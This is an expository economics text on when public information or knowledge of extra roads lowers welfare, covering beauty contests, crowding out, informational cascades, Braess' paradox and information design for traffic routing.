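Suppose good news raises an investor's own return by 10 per unit but the return to society by only 2, because the rest comes at other people's expense. Investing k units more or less than usual costs k²/2. An investor who hears the news adds 10 units, which changes society's payoff by 2 × 10 − 50 = −30. Without the news, she would have invested her usual amount and society would have avoided this loss. Bad news of the same size makes her cut back by 10 units and also leaves society worse off by 30. In this example, information does harm whenever the social return moves less than half as much as the private one.

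Angeletos, Iovino and La'O (2011), in *Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information*, applied this idea to booms and recessions. Some come from changes in technology or in what people want, and the economy ought to respond to these changes. In their model, more precise information about them always raises welfare, however strongly firms' decisions depend on one another. Others come from changes in distortions, such as firms' power to charge more than their costs. More precise information about distortions makes output swing further from its ideal level. It also reduces uncertainty, which brings average output closer to the ideal, but this benefit outweighs the harm only if the distortions are large on average.

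To see which case fits the United States, Angeletos and colleagues used estimates of the sources of American business cycles from a 2007 study by Smets and Wouters. Changes in technology mattered enough for more information to raise welfare overall. The calculation is rough, and the result would change if distortions caused more of the fluctuations than those estimates imply. It is still a stronger argument for central bank openness than the beauty contest model is for silence, because it derives the welfare effects from a model of production and spending rather than from an assumed desire to match others.

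### When a public report replaces research

These results assume that people's private information is fixed. But if research takes time or money, people do less of it when a free public report improves, an effect economists call *crowding out*.

*The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2014) studies crowding out in the beauty contest. Suppose r = 0.5 and each unit of research precision costs 1. If the bulletin has a precision of α, each investor chooses research with a precision of 1 − 2α. She gives up two units of her own precision for every unit the bulletin gains, because the bulletin also helps her predict what other investors will do. The table shows what happens when the bulletin's precision rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The loss from mistakes is 1 − r times the average squared error, which puts it in the same units as the cost of research.

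| Bulletin | Research | Loss from mistakes | Cost of research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 (if unchanged) | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 (what investors choose) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The better bulletin would reduce investors' mistakes if they kept up their research. Instead, they halve their research and their mistakes get worse, but they are still better off because they save more on research than they lose from the worse mistakes. Someone who looked only at the quality of their decisions would wrongly conclude that the bulletin had harmed them.

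Colombo and Femminis showed in 2008 that if the cost of research is proportional to its precision, a more precise public signal always raises welfare in the beauty contest, after research costs are subtracted. This holds for any value of r. Ui proved that among cost curves where each extra unit of precision costs at least as much as the last, only proportional costs guarantee this result.

When each extra unit of precision costs more than the last, investors who cut back give up the most expensive units first. The remaining units are cheaper, so they stop cutting sooner. Crowding out is then weaker and saves less money, and overreaction to the bulletin can outweigh the saving. For example, if the cost rises with the square of precision, public information can do harm only if r is above 0.75, compared with 0.5 when private precision is fixed. Even at r = 0.9, extra public precision hurts only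 while the bulletin is less than about 6% as precise as the research. Svensson's doubts about the size of the effect therefore apply here too.

Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, extends the analysis to other games. Ui also describes Colombo, Femminis and Pavan's (2014) finding that crowding out makes public information less valuable than it would be with fixed research if and only if people already do less research than is socially optimal. Ui then considers an official who knows nothing about the cost of research and judges each policy by its worst possible outcome. In the beauty contest, the worst case is always a proportional cost, for which more public precision helps. The official should therefore publish the most precise report possible, even though it could do harm under the true cost.

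Some of these results can reverse if the cost of acquiring private information takes a different form. In Ui (2022), *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition*, the cost is proportional to the uncertainty removed, so each halving of the error variance costs the same. A more accurate public report then reduces what people know in total, from public and private sources combined, if and only if their actions are strategic complements. When private information is fixed, a public report can lower the total profit of firms that compete on quantity, but not that of investors who benefit from one another's investment. With Ui's cost, it can hurt the investors but not the firms. It can also do harm in the beauty contest when r is below one half. To predict the effect of an announcement, an official would need to know both how much people want to match one another and how the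 cost of their research rises with what they learn.

### Being hurt by what two other people share

In the models above, everyone cares equally about everyone else. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, Murayama (2026) models people who want to match only certain others. In this model, unlike in the beauty contest, a closer match benefits the group. If everyone has equally strong ties, public information always raises welfare.

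Suppose two veterans on a team each put a weight of 0.95 on matching the other and 0.05 on being right. A newcomer puts 0.2 on matching one of the veterans and 0.8 on being right. Nobody tries to match the newcomer. Each person has a private signal with a precision of 1, and the public signal has a precision of 1/19.

The veterans give the public signal a weight of 51% because it helps them coordinate, although its accuracy alone would justify only 5%. Each veteran's loss falls from 1.95 to 0.71. The newcomer's loss rises from 1.20 to 1.61 because the actions of the person she is following now vary with the errors in a poor signal. Ignoring the signal would raise her loss further, to 2.05.

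The public signal hurts the newcomer because both veterans see it. If the veteran she doesn't follow instead saw a separate signal, equally precise but with its own error, the two veterans could no longer use the public signal to coordinate. The one she follows would then give it only its justified weight, and the newcomer's loss would be 1.12, lower than with no public signal.

The team as a whole gains from the public signal, since the veterans gain more than the newcomer loses. If seven or more newcomers followed the same veteran, the team would lose. Murayama suggests that markets in which a small, tightly linked group of dealers trades with many outsiders have roughly this structure. In the three-person case, though, the newcomer can lose only if private signals are more than about four times as precise as the public one.

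The same problem can make people keep useful information to themselves. A newcomer who could publish her own signal might withhold it to stop the veterans from overreacting to it, even if the team would gain from seeing it.

### Crowds that copy earlier choices

Public information can also do harm when people learn by watching one another, even if no one's payoff depends on what others do. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describe people who choose one after another and see earlier choices but not the private signals behind them. An *informational cascade* begins when someone does best to copy earlier choices whatever her own signal is.

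Suppose doctors decide in turn whether to adopt a new treatment, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each has a private signal that is correct 70% of the time.

1. The first doctor follows her signal.
2. The second can work out the first doctor's signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin.
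3. If the first two made the same choice, the third copies them. Their choices favour that option by about 3 to 1, while her own signal can favour the other by only 7 to 3. Her choice tells the fourth doctor nothing new, so he copies too, and so does everyone after him.
4. If the first two made different choices, their signals cancel out and the third doctor starts afresh.

The first two doctors are both right with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. Otherwise the process starts again. The chance that the crowd ends up with the right choice is therefore 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 0.753. For private signals of accuracy p, the general formula is

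p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

If the doctors could see one another's signals, the group would become almost certain to choose correctly as it grew, but in a cascade nearly all of those signals go unused.

The formula assumes that doctors with balanced evidence toss a coin. If they followed their own signals instead, the first two doctors' choices would reveal their signals, and the crowd would be right with probability 0.845. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that a little overconfidence can therefore help a crowd, because an overconfident person follows her own signal when she should be undecided.

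Now suppose a health agency publishes a forecast before the first doctor chooses.

| Accuracy of forecast | What the doctors do | Eventual accuracy of the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | The first follows her own signal | 0.753 |
| 0.69 | The first still follows her own signal | 0.804 |
| 0.71 | Everyone follows the forecast | 0.71 |
| 0.85 | Everyone follows the forecast | 0.85 |

When the forecast's accuracy is 0.69, it is slightly less reliable than the first doctor's own signal, so her choice still reveals what she saw, and later doctors can combine her signal with the forecast. When the forecast's accuracy is 0.71, she does better to follow it whatever her signal is. Her choice then no longer reveals her signal, and everyone after her also does better to follow the forecast. Raising the forecast's accuracy by two percentage points therefore lowers the crowd's accuracy by about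 nine percentage points.

Each doctor is right to follow the better forecast, but the harm arises because the others can then no longer learn her private signal from her choice. A forecast slightly more accurate than private signals raises the first two doctors' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.71. It lowers the third doctor's from 0.742 to 0.71, and later ones lose slightly more. The 2021 survey's claim that everyone loses from such a forecast is therefore not quite true.

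A well-informed person who chooses first can have the same effect as the forecast. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so junior judges gave their opinions before they could defer to senior ones.

Public information that arrives after a cascade has started can help, because the cascade rests on little evidence. Suppose the first two doctors adopt the treatment, and a forecast with an accuracy of 0.70 then advises against it. The evidence is now balanced enough that the third doctor follows her own signal, and the others start learning from one another's choices again.

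Cascades also depend on people having only a few options. If each doctor chose what share of patients to treat, and even a small change in her beliefs changed that share, the others could work out her signal from her choice. The doctors would then keep learning from one another, with or without a forecast.

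## Can drivers lose by learning about more roads?

The investors, depositors and doctors in the earlier examples all received news about an uncertain fact, whereas drivers who learn about a new road gain another option. The extra option can't hurt a driver who has the roads to herself, but it can hurt drivers who share them, even if they all know exactly how long every route takes.

### A shortcut that slows everyone down

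The mathematician Dietrich Braess published the classic example in 1968. Suppose drivers travel from a suburb to a city by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it, and a wide stretch, which takes one hour however busy it is. The narrow stretch comes first on the western route and last on the eastern route. In equilibrium, half the drivers take each route and every trip lasts 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 hours.

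Now suppose a link that takes no time to cross opens between the midpoints of the two routes. A driver can use it to take both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones. The first driver to do this needs only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 hour, so others follow and the narrow stretches fill up. In the new equilibrium, everybody takes both narrow stretches, each stretch takes an hour, and every trip lasts 2 hours. Nobody gains by going back to an old route, because that would also take 2 hours. The extra road has made every trip longer, which is known as *Braess' paradox*.

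Drivers can't use a road they haven't heard of, so the same numbers apply if the link was always there and all the drivers discover it at once. *Epistemic Horizon Minority Games* (Alpay and Sarıoğlu, 2026) presents the example this way. If only a share p of the drivers discover the link, they all use it, and the rest split evenly between the old routes. Each narrow stretch then carries a share (1 + p)/2 of the traffic. The trip takes 1 + p hours for drivers who know the link and (3 + p)/2 hours for those who don't.

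| Share who know the link | Hours for those who know | Hours for those who don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.78 |
| 100% | 2.00 | – | 2.00 |

The first drivers to hear of the link gain, but anyone who doesn't know about it loses from the start. Once half of all drivers know about the link, their trip takes 1.5 hours again, as it did when nobody knew. If more drivers learn of it, even those who use it are worse off than before. But until everyone knows, drivers who use the link are faster than those who don't, so each driver has a reason to find out about it, just as each fishing crew had a reason to buy a survey.

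Drivers in this example care only about how long each route takes, so knowing how many others have heard of the link makes no difference. In Alpay and Sarıoğlu's own model it does matter, because people find an option more attractive if they think few others know of it. Two announcements that reach the same drivers can then produce different traffic if only one of them leads each driver to think that few others know of the link.

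### Two groups who know different roads

Drivers know different roads, depending on their experience, their friends and the app they use. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) asks whether a group of drivers can lose when it alone learns of a new road. The model groups drivers by the roads they know. In equilibrium, no driver could shorten her trip by switching to another route she knows. All the routes used by one group therefore take the same time, but one group's trips may take longer than another's. An *informational Braess' paradox* occurs if one group learns of more roads, the other groups' knowledge stays the same, and the first group's equilibrium travel time rises. If all drivers belong to a single group, this is the ordinary Braess' paradox.

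Depositors could lose because a report allowed a shift from a calm equilibrium to a panic. Drivers in this model can't lose in that way, because each road has the same cost in every equilibrium. The proof uses a quantity called the *potential*, which is the sum of the costs that drivers would meet on joining each road if it filled up from empty to its actual traffic. The potential falls whenever a driver switches to a route with a lower cost, and at equilibrium it can fall no further. Learning of more roads gives drivers more ways to lower the potential, so its value at equilibrium never rises. But the potential leaves out the delay that each driver causes to those already on the road, so the *social cost*, the total travel cost of all drivers, can rise while the potential falls. In Braess's example, discovering the link lowers the potential from 1.25 to 1 and raises the social cost from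 1.5 to 2.

Acemoglu and colleagues' main example has five roads, which we name here. A lane and a hill road lead from a suburb to a village, a bridge and a tunnel lead from the village to the city, and a motorway runs directly from the suburb to the city. There are 3,250 commuters, who know the hill road, the bridge and the motorway, and 1,000 locals, who know the lane, the tunnel and the motorway. The commuters then learn about the lane.

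| Road | Cost with x thousand drivers | Traffic before (thousands) | Cost before | Traffic after (thousands) | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | x/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Hill road | x + 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Bridge | 4x/3 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Tunnel | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Motorway | x | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

1. At first, every driver pays 2.5. The locals take the lane and the tunnel, which cost 0.5 + 2. Of the commuters, 750 take the hill road and the bridge, which cost 1.5 + 1, and the other 2,500 take the motorway.
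2. When the commuters discover the lane, it costs only a third as much as the hill road, so many of them switch to it. If the locals did not react, the commuters' cost would settle at 2.25, which is better than before.
3. But the extra traffic in the lane would raise the cost of the locals' route to about 2.92, while the motorway would cost only 2.25. The locals therefore move to the motorway.
4. Their arrival pushes more commuters off the motorway and onto the lane and the bridge. In the new equilibrium, 1,500 commuters take the lane and the bridge, everyone else takes the motorway, and every driver pays 2.75.

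The lane would have reduced each commuter's cost by 0.25, but the locals' reaction raises it by 0.5. The tunnel, the only road that never gets congested, is now empty, like the wide stretches in Braess's network. A commuter can't avoid this loss by ignoring the lane, because her cost is 2.75 on the motorway and also 2.75 on the hill road and the bridge together. The commuters and the locals lose equally, and the social cost rises by 10%.

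With the same roads and number of locals, learning about the lane hurts the commuters only when there are between about 2,550 and 3,810 of them.

| Commuters | Commuters' cost before | Commuters' cost after | Locals' cost before | Locals' cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.14 | 1.94 | 2.14 | 1.94 |
| 3,250 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| 4,500 | 3.38 | 3.06 | 2.50 | 3.06 |

Everyone gains from the commuters' discovery when there is less traffic, but when there is more, the commuters gain and the locals lose. The same knowledge could therefore help the locals at one time of day and hurt them at another.

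Acemoglu and colleagues show that infinitely many other cost functions produce the paradox on these five roads. What matters is the slope, or how steeply a road's cost rises with traffic. Whenever the slopes for the lane and the bridge add up to more than the slope for the motorway, we can choose the remaining numbers so that the learners lose.

### Which road networks are safe?

Acemoglu and colleagues identified exactly which networks prevent the paradox when all drivers have the same origin and destination. On these networks, it can't happen regardless of the roads' travel times, the amount of traffic or what each group of drivers knows at first.

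A network is *linearly independent* if every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. Examples are several separate roads side by side, or a single road that later forks into several. A *series of linearly independent* networks joins such networks end to end, so that all traffic passes through every joint. The informational paradox cannot occur on either kind of network, but on any other network, some combination of travel times, traffic and known roads produces it.

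The ordinary paradox requires a more complex network. Milchtaich proved in 2006 that it is impossible if and only if the network is *series-parallel*, meaning that no two routes use the same road in opposite directions. Braess's network is not series-parallel, because one route could cross the link from west to east and another from east to west.

| Network | Ordinary paradox | Informational paradox |
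|---|---|---|
| Two roads side by side | Impossible | Impossible |
| Two such pairs, joined at a village | Impossible | Impossible |
| The same, plus a motorway that avoids the village | Impossible | Possible |
| Two routes with a link between their midpoints | Possible | Possible |

The second network has four routes, and each road belongs to two of them, so the network as a whole is not linearly independent. But each pair of roads is linearly independent on its own, and all drivers pass through the village, so they can treat the trip as two separate choices. The motorway in the third network, from the commuters' example, means drivers can no longer make those choices separately. On that network, discovering another road can hurt drivers only if different drivers know different roads.

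In most real road networks, drivers can lose by learning about more roads. Roman and Turrini (2019) point out in *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* that any street grid contains Braess's network. A computer can quickly test whether a network has this problem, in a time roughly proportional to the number of roads and junctions.

### Why the theorem holds

Acemoglu and colleagues prove by contradiction that if a road network is a series of linearly independent parts, a group of drivers that learns of new roads cannot end up worse off.

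1. A group's travel cost is the sum of its costs in the separate parts, so the learners' cost must have risen in at least one part. The rest of the argument concerns that part.
2. Divide the groups into losers, whose cost in this part has risen, and the rest. Milchtaich's work implies that in a linearly independent network at least one group doesn't lose. Divide the routes in the same way, into those that have become dearer and the rest.
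3. Before the change, the losers used only routes that have since become dearer. If an old route of theirs had not become dearer, they could still take it and would not be losing.
4. After the change, the other groups use none of the dearer routes. They have known the same routes all along, and those routes never cost less than what these groups used to pay. The routes now cost more, while the groups themselves pay no more than before.
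5. The dearer routes therefore carry no more traffic in total than before, and the other routes carry no less. In a linearly independent network, such a shift can't make every route in the first set dearer and none in the second.

The last step is easy to see when the roads run side by side. If a set of roads carries no more traffic in total, at least one road in the set carries no more than before, so that road can't have become slower. Most of the proof extends this argument to all linearly independent networks. It can fail in other networks. In the commuters' example, both groups lose at once, which step 2 rules out for linearly independent networks.

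Examples are enough to prove the other half of the theorem. Acemoglu and colleagues list nine small networks, including Braess's and the commuters', and show that every unsafe network contains at least one of them. They assign the harmful costs to the roads in the small network. If the large network has additional roads between the small network's junctions, they assume that no driver knows about them.

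### When the last uninformed drivers catch up

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that a weaker condition is enough when one group learns all the roads and every other group already knows them. In that case, the group that learns can't lose if the network is series-parallel.

The commuters' network meets this condition. Suppose the locals know all five roads from the start, while the commuters know only the hill road, the bridge and the motorway. The locals take the lane and the bridge, at a cost of 2.3 each. This makes the bridge busier and raises each commuter's cost to 2.9, compared with 2.5 when the locals knew less. If the commuters then learn about every road, everyone's cost becomes 2.75, which is 0.15 lower for each commuter and 0.45 higher for each local. The final cost is the same as in the original example, but here the commuters gain by learning because they started at 2.9 instead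 of 2.5.

### How large can the loss be?

If travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, as in all these examples, drivers' total travel time in equilibrium is at most a third higher than the lowest total a planner could achieve by assigning each driver a route she knows. Roughgarden and Tardos proved this limit in 2002 for drivers who know every road, and Acemoglu and colleagues extended it to groups of drivers who know different roads.

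After drivers learn of more roads, a planner could still assign them their old routes, so the lowest achievable total travel time is no higher than their total before. If the travel time on each road rises in a straight line with traffic, drivers choosing their own routes end up with a total at most a third above the lowest achievable, so learning can raise their total by at most a third. Braess's example, where the total rises from 1.5 to 2, reaches this limit. If travel times can rise more steeply, as they do on roads that jam when full, there is no general limit.

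A single group can fare worse than the average. In another of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, one group knows only a road that slows as traffic increases, while a second group also knows a road that always takes one unit of time. In equilibrium, the second group fills the road both groups know until it takes one unit too. The planner would put half as much traffic on that road, which would halve the first group's travel time.

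### Drivers with different destinations

So far, all drivers have had the same origin and destination. In a real city they don't, which complicates the theory. Roman and Turrini studied ring networks, where every driver can go clockwise or anticlockwise, and concluded that a group of drivers that learns it can also go the other way never loses, whatever the other drivers' origins and destinations.

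Roman and Turrini give the example of a stadium. If each block of seats has a single exit onto a circular walkway, signs that show people the other way around the walkway can't lengthen the journey of those who read them. But if people can also walk between blocks before they leave, the signs may make that journey longer. Roman and Turrini suggest that planners of evacuation routes should take this into account.

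The result holds, but the original proof does not. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *When does additional information lead to longer travel time in multi-origin-destination networks?*, found "irremediable flaws" in it and supplied a different proof. They also settled which networks with several origins and destinations are safe, a question that Acemoglu and colleagues had left open. There are two conditions:

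- For each origin and destination, the roads that connect them must form a series of linearly independent parts.
- Where drivers with different trips share one of these parts, they must either enter and leave it at the same two points, or the part must be a ring.

On a ring-shaped road network, learning about more roads does not make the drivers who learn about them worse off. But Acemoglu and colleagues note that adding a road to a ring can lengthen travel times for drivers making a different trip, including drivers who never use the new road.

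### When other drivers pay

For a city, the social cost matters more than the cost to one group. Roman and Turrini showed that in any network with a real choice of routes, some combination of costs and known roads makes the social cost rise when one group learns about more roads.

Telling some drivers about another road can increase total travel time, even when there are only two roads. Suppose a wide road always takes 2 minutes, and a narrow road takes x minutes when x thousand drivers use it. There are 1,000 residents, who know both roads, and 1,000 visitors, who know only the wide one. The residents take the narrow road for 1 minute each and the visitors take the wide road for 2 minutes each, so total travel time is 3,000 minutes. If the visitors learn about the narrow road, they switch to it, because it is faster until all 2,000 drivers are using it. Every trip then takes 2 minutes, so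 the visitors save no time, the residents' trips take twice as long, and total travel time rises to 4,000 minutes.

(Roman and Turrini's preprint gives the same totals of 3 and 4, but it has the visitors knowing only the narrow road at first. This must be a slip, because all 2,000 drivers would then use the narrow road both before and after, and the total would be 4 throughout. The published version, *Multi-Population Congestion Games With Incomplete Information* (2019), leaves the example as an exercise for the reader.)

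With slightly less traffic, the visitors gain from learning about the narrow road. If each group has 900 drivers, the visitors' travel time falls from 2 to 1.8, while the residents' rises from 0.9 to 1.8. A visitor who switches to the narrow road saves a little time but ignores the delay she causes everyone else on it. Not knowing about the road had kept her off it, as a toll would. Every network with at least two routes contains a pair of roads like this one, so the result applies to all such networks.

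This is a much weaker paradox than the commuters' loss. The people who receive the information lose nothing in this example, so the result would not surprise anyone who already accepted that a driver can gain while delaying others. Economists have known since Pigou's work in 1920 that drivers overuse roads that can become congested, and a toll on the narrow road would solve the problem.

### Navigation systems that remember more

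A navigation system that remembers only some routes can have the same effect as an uninformed driver. Alqithami (2026), in *Endogenous Information in Routing Games*, studies systems that store a limited number of routes and forget the rest. The simplest case is the two-road example at half the scale, with one unit of traffic, a wide road that costs 1 and a narrow road that costs x. If the system forgets the narrow road for a share α of drivers, the social cost is

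α × 1 + (1 − α) × (1 − α) = 1 − α + α².

The cost is lowest at α = ½, where it equals 0.75. If the system stores both roads for every driver, the cost rises to 1. Alqithami extends this result to every network with at least two routes, but the extension largely repeats Roman and Turrini's finding.

The newer part of the work models memory. Each day, a traveller chooses among the routes stored in memory and one other route suggested at random. The traveller usually picks a faster one but sometimes makes a mistake, and the chosen route goes to the top of memory. Mistakes reduce the harm from full knowledge. When both roads are always in memory, about a quarter of travellers still take the wide road, so the social cost is 0.82 instead of the 1 it would be without mistakes. The system could also steer travellers towards the best split by displaying the narrow road less prominently, without hiding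 it.

On Braess's network, which has three routes, the equilibrium costs barely depend on how much the system remembers:

| Routes remembered | Equilibrium cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.671 |
| 2 | 1.691 |
| 3 | 1.671 |

Remembering two routes is about 1.2% worse than remembering one. Alqithami does not count this as a paradox, because a larger memory might make some routes less available, and then travellers would not simply have more to choose from. Remembering three routes must be exactly as good as remembering one, since in both cases travellers end up choosing as if they could see the whole network.

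Alqithami's simulations also raise doubts about relying on equilibrium at all. When travellers all react to the previous day's traffic, they can crowd onto whichever route was quick that day. In a simulation based on the road network of Sioux Falls, with eight routes for each trip and two in memory, the average daily cost was 2.13 million units, compared with 0.95 million if the same travellers had followed their average pattern every day. The extra cost of these swings would far outweigh the 10% loss in the commuters' example. However, the model assumes that everyone adjusts at the same moment, and Alqithami did not fit it to the choices of real drivers.

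### How often would drivers lose?

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that, because so few real networks are safe, the paradox is "difficult to rule out in practice" and route guidance may make traffic worse. The first claim follows from the theorem, but the second doesn't. A network is unsafe if *some* combination of costs, traffic levels and known roads causes harm. Most other combinations may cause none, and in the commuters' example harm occurs only within a limited range of traffic. Acemoglu and colleagues also describe the informational paradox as much more pervasive than the ordinary one. They proved that it can occur on more kinds of network, but not that it occurs more often on any of them.

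Another reason for caution is that the proof can produce the paradox on a large network by assuming that nobody knows most of the surrounding roads. Drivers in a real city know many of those roads and could use them to avoid the congestion. Navigation apps also show most of their users nearly the same map, so the commuters' problem, in which each group knows roads that the other doesn't, should become less common as more drivers use the apps. The ordinary paradox would remain possible, since street grids contain Braess's network.

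Drivers would also have to reach the equilibrium that the theory predicts. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) argues that perfectly rational drivers with perfect traffic information would reach it, so the ordinary paradox should appear. In *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) raise the possibility that drivers who rely on realistic information, from apps or their own experience, never reach it.

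Acemoglu and colleagues leave open how likely travel times are to follow a pattern that causes harm and whether anyone can find the paradox on real roads, which would take traffic data to answer. Their model also covers only part of what a navigation app does. Its drivers learn of new roads but already know the exact travel time on every route they can take, so no signal becomes more accurate. Reports of accidents and closures change what drivers believe about roads they already know, and the theorem about safe networks does not apply to such reports.

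## What should be disclosed when full disclosure does harm?

Reports of closures can slow traffic on Braess's network even if every driver already knows every road. Suppose snow closes the link between the two routes on half of all mornings. Crossing the link takes no time when it is open and 2 units of time when it is closed.

### A road report that makes every trip longer

Without a report, the link takes 1 unit of time on average. A driver who used it would travel for 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 units, compared with 1.5 on either old route, so nobody takes it. Now suppose the radio broadcasts a report that is correct with probability q.

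1. After a report of "closed", the link costs 2q on average, which is at least 1. Nobody uses it and everyone pays 1.5.
2. After a report of "open", the link costs 2(1 − q) on average. If a share m of drivers use it, each narrow stretch carries a share (1 + m)/2 of the traffic. The route over the link then costs (1 + m) + 2(1 − q), and each old route costs (1 + m)/2 + 1.
3. These costs are equal when m = 4q − 3. If q is 0.75 or less, the link isn't worth using even for the first driver.
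4. If q is above 0.75, drivers move to the link until every route costs 2q.
5. The two reports are equally likely, so the average cost is ½ × 2q + ½ × 1.5 = q + 0.75.

| Accuracy of report | Share using the link after "open" | Cost after "open" | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or less | 0% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| 100% | 100% | 2.00 | 1.75 |

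If only one driver heard the 90% report, she would pay 1.2 on mornings when it was "open". When every driver hears it, they all pay 1.8 on those mornings, including those who ignore it and stay on the old routes.

The best policy here is not to tell drivers whether the link is open. Even a planner who could assign routes would keep the link empty on mornings when it is open, because sending a share m of drivers over it raises the average travel time from 1.5 to 1.5 + m²/2.

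### Noisy reports and the best share of informed drivers

In other traffic models, only inaccurate reports do harm. *Does providing information to drivers reduce traffic congestion?* (Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey, 1991) models a morning rush hour in which commuters choose a departure time and one of two routes, whose capacities vary at random. Telling everyone the exact capacities lowers expected costs, but imperfect information may not, because commuters can change their departure times in ways that make congestion worse.

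They concentrated on two extremes, in which either one commuter is informed or all of them are. Liu, Amin and Schwartz (2016), in *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games*, filled in the cases between. In their numerical example, 5,000 drivers an hour choose between two roads. The main road takes 19 minutes plus 1 minute for every thousand drivers on it, or plus 3 minutes per thousand after an accident. The other road never has accidents and takes 21 minutes plus 2 minutes per thousand. Some drivers always know whether there has been an accident, and the rest know only how often accidents happen. If there is an accident on one day in five, their formulas give these averages:

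| Share of drivers informed | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23.94 |
| 28% | 23.60 |
| 76% | 23.60 |
| 80% or more | 23.64 |

Informing the first 28% of drivers achieves all of the possible gain. Uninformed drivers also benefit, because informed drivers leave the main road after an accident. Once 80% of drivers are informed, the informed do no better than the uninformed, which is a problem for a company that sells traffic information. If accidents happen on 60% of days, the best share to inform rises to 73%.

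But in this example, telling everyone adds less than three seconds to a trip of nearly 24 minutes. Even that delay depends on the odd assumption that uninformed drivers don't realise how closely informed drivers' choices follow the accidents. If they did, informing everyone would add less than a fifth of a second. Liu and colleagues also worked out how drivers respond to noisy reports, but they calculated the effect on travel time only for perfect ones.

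A traffic authority can also keep drivers from crowding onto one road by giving them less precise information. *Signalling and obfuscation for congestion control* (2014) describes two models in which withholding some information lowers the total cost. In one of them, the authority broadcasts a range instead of a single figure, and cautious and bold drivers respond to it differently.

### Persuading one person

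*Information design* means choosing who is told what, and how precisely, to influence equilibrium behaviour. Gu and Zhang trace it to a 2011 paper by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, who called the case with one receiver *Bayesian persuasion*. A sender chooses a rule that links messages to states, and the receiver, who knows the rule, sees a message and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

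Suppose a city wants a visitor to take the bus from a car park on the outskirts. The central car park is full on 30% of days, and she takes the bus only if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that it is full. With no information, she always drives in. If the city publishes whether the central car park is full each day, she takes the bus on the 30% of days when it is.

The city can do better with a warning sign that it lights on every day when the car park is full and on three-sevenths of the other days. The sign is then lit on 60% of days, and the car park is full on half of those. A lit sign is just enough to make the visitor take the bus, so she takes it twice as often as she would under full disclosure. She knows the rule, so the city doesn't deceive her, and she is exactly as well off as she would be with no sign. The regulator in Goldstein and Leitner's model uses the same method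 when it passes all the strong banks and some of the weak ones.

### Advice that people want to follow

With many receivers, the designer can send each a different message, but also has to consider how they react to one another. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris showed, in papers from 2016 and 2019, that the designer can simply recommend an action to each person instead of considering every possible set of messages, provided that everyone wants to follow their recommendation, a condition called *obedience*.

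Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, prove that the simplification works for large crowds of drivers. For any set of messages and the equilibrium it produces, one can replace every message that leads a driver to take route i with "take route i". Route i was the best choice after each of the original messages, so it is still the best choice for a driver who knows only that she received one of them. The traffic therefore stays the same.

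Write P(θ) for the probability of state θ, πᵢ(θ) for the share of drivers whom the planner sends to route i in that state, and cᵢ(θ) for the cost of route i when everyone follows the advice. Advice is obedient if, for every pair of routes i and j,

Σ_θ P(θ) πᵢ(θ) [cᵢ(θ) − cⱼ(θ)] ≤ 0.

Drivers whom the planner sends to route i must expect it to be at least as fast as route j, given what the advice reveals about the state.

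An example shows how much private advice can achieve. A safe road always costs each driver 1. A risky road costs each driver its load (the share of drivers on it) on good days and its load plus 3 on bad days. Good and bad days are equally likely.

- With no information, the risky road costs at least 1.5 on average. Everyone takes the safe road and pays 1.
- With full disclosure, everyone takes the risky road on good days, which brings its cost up to 1. On bad days everyone takes the safe road and also pays 1.
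- Any other public signal gives the same result. Drivers move to the risky road until its expected cost is 1, or avoid it altogether.

A planner would put half the drivers on the risky road on good days. Their travel time would be 0.5 and the other drivers' would be 1, for an average of 0.75. Since everyone's travel time is 1 on bad days, the overall average would be 0.875. The planner can achieve this by sending each driver a private message. On good days a randomly chosen half get "risky" and the rest get "safe". On bad days everyone gets "safe".

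Both groups follow their recommendations. A driver told "risky" knows that it is a good day and that her loss will be 0.5 instead of 1. A driver told "safe" thinks the chance of a good day is (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = ⅓. Her expected loss on the risky road would be ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 3 = 2.17, compared with 1 on the safe road. In the formula, the sums are −0.125 for "risky" and −0.875 for "safe", so both conditions hold.

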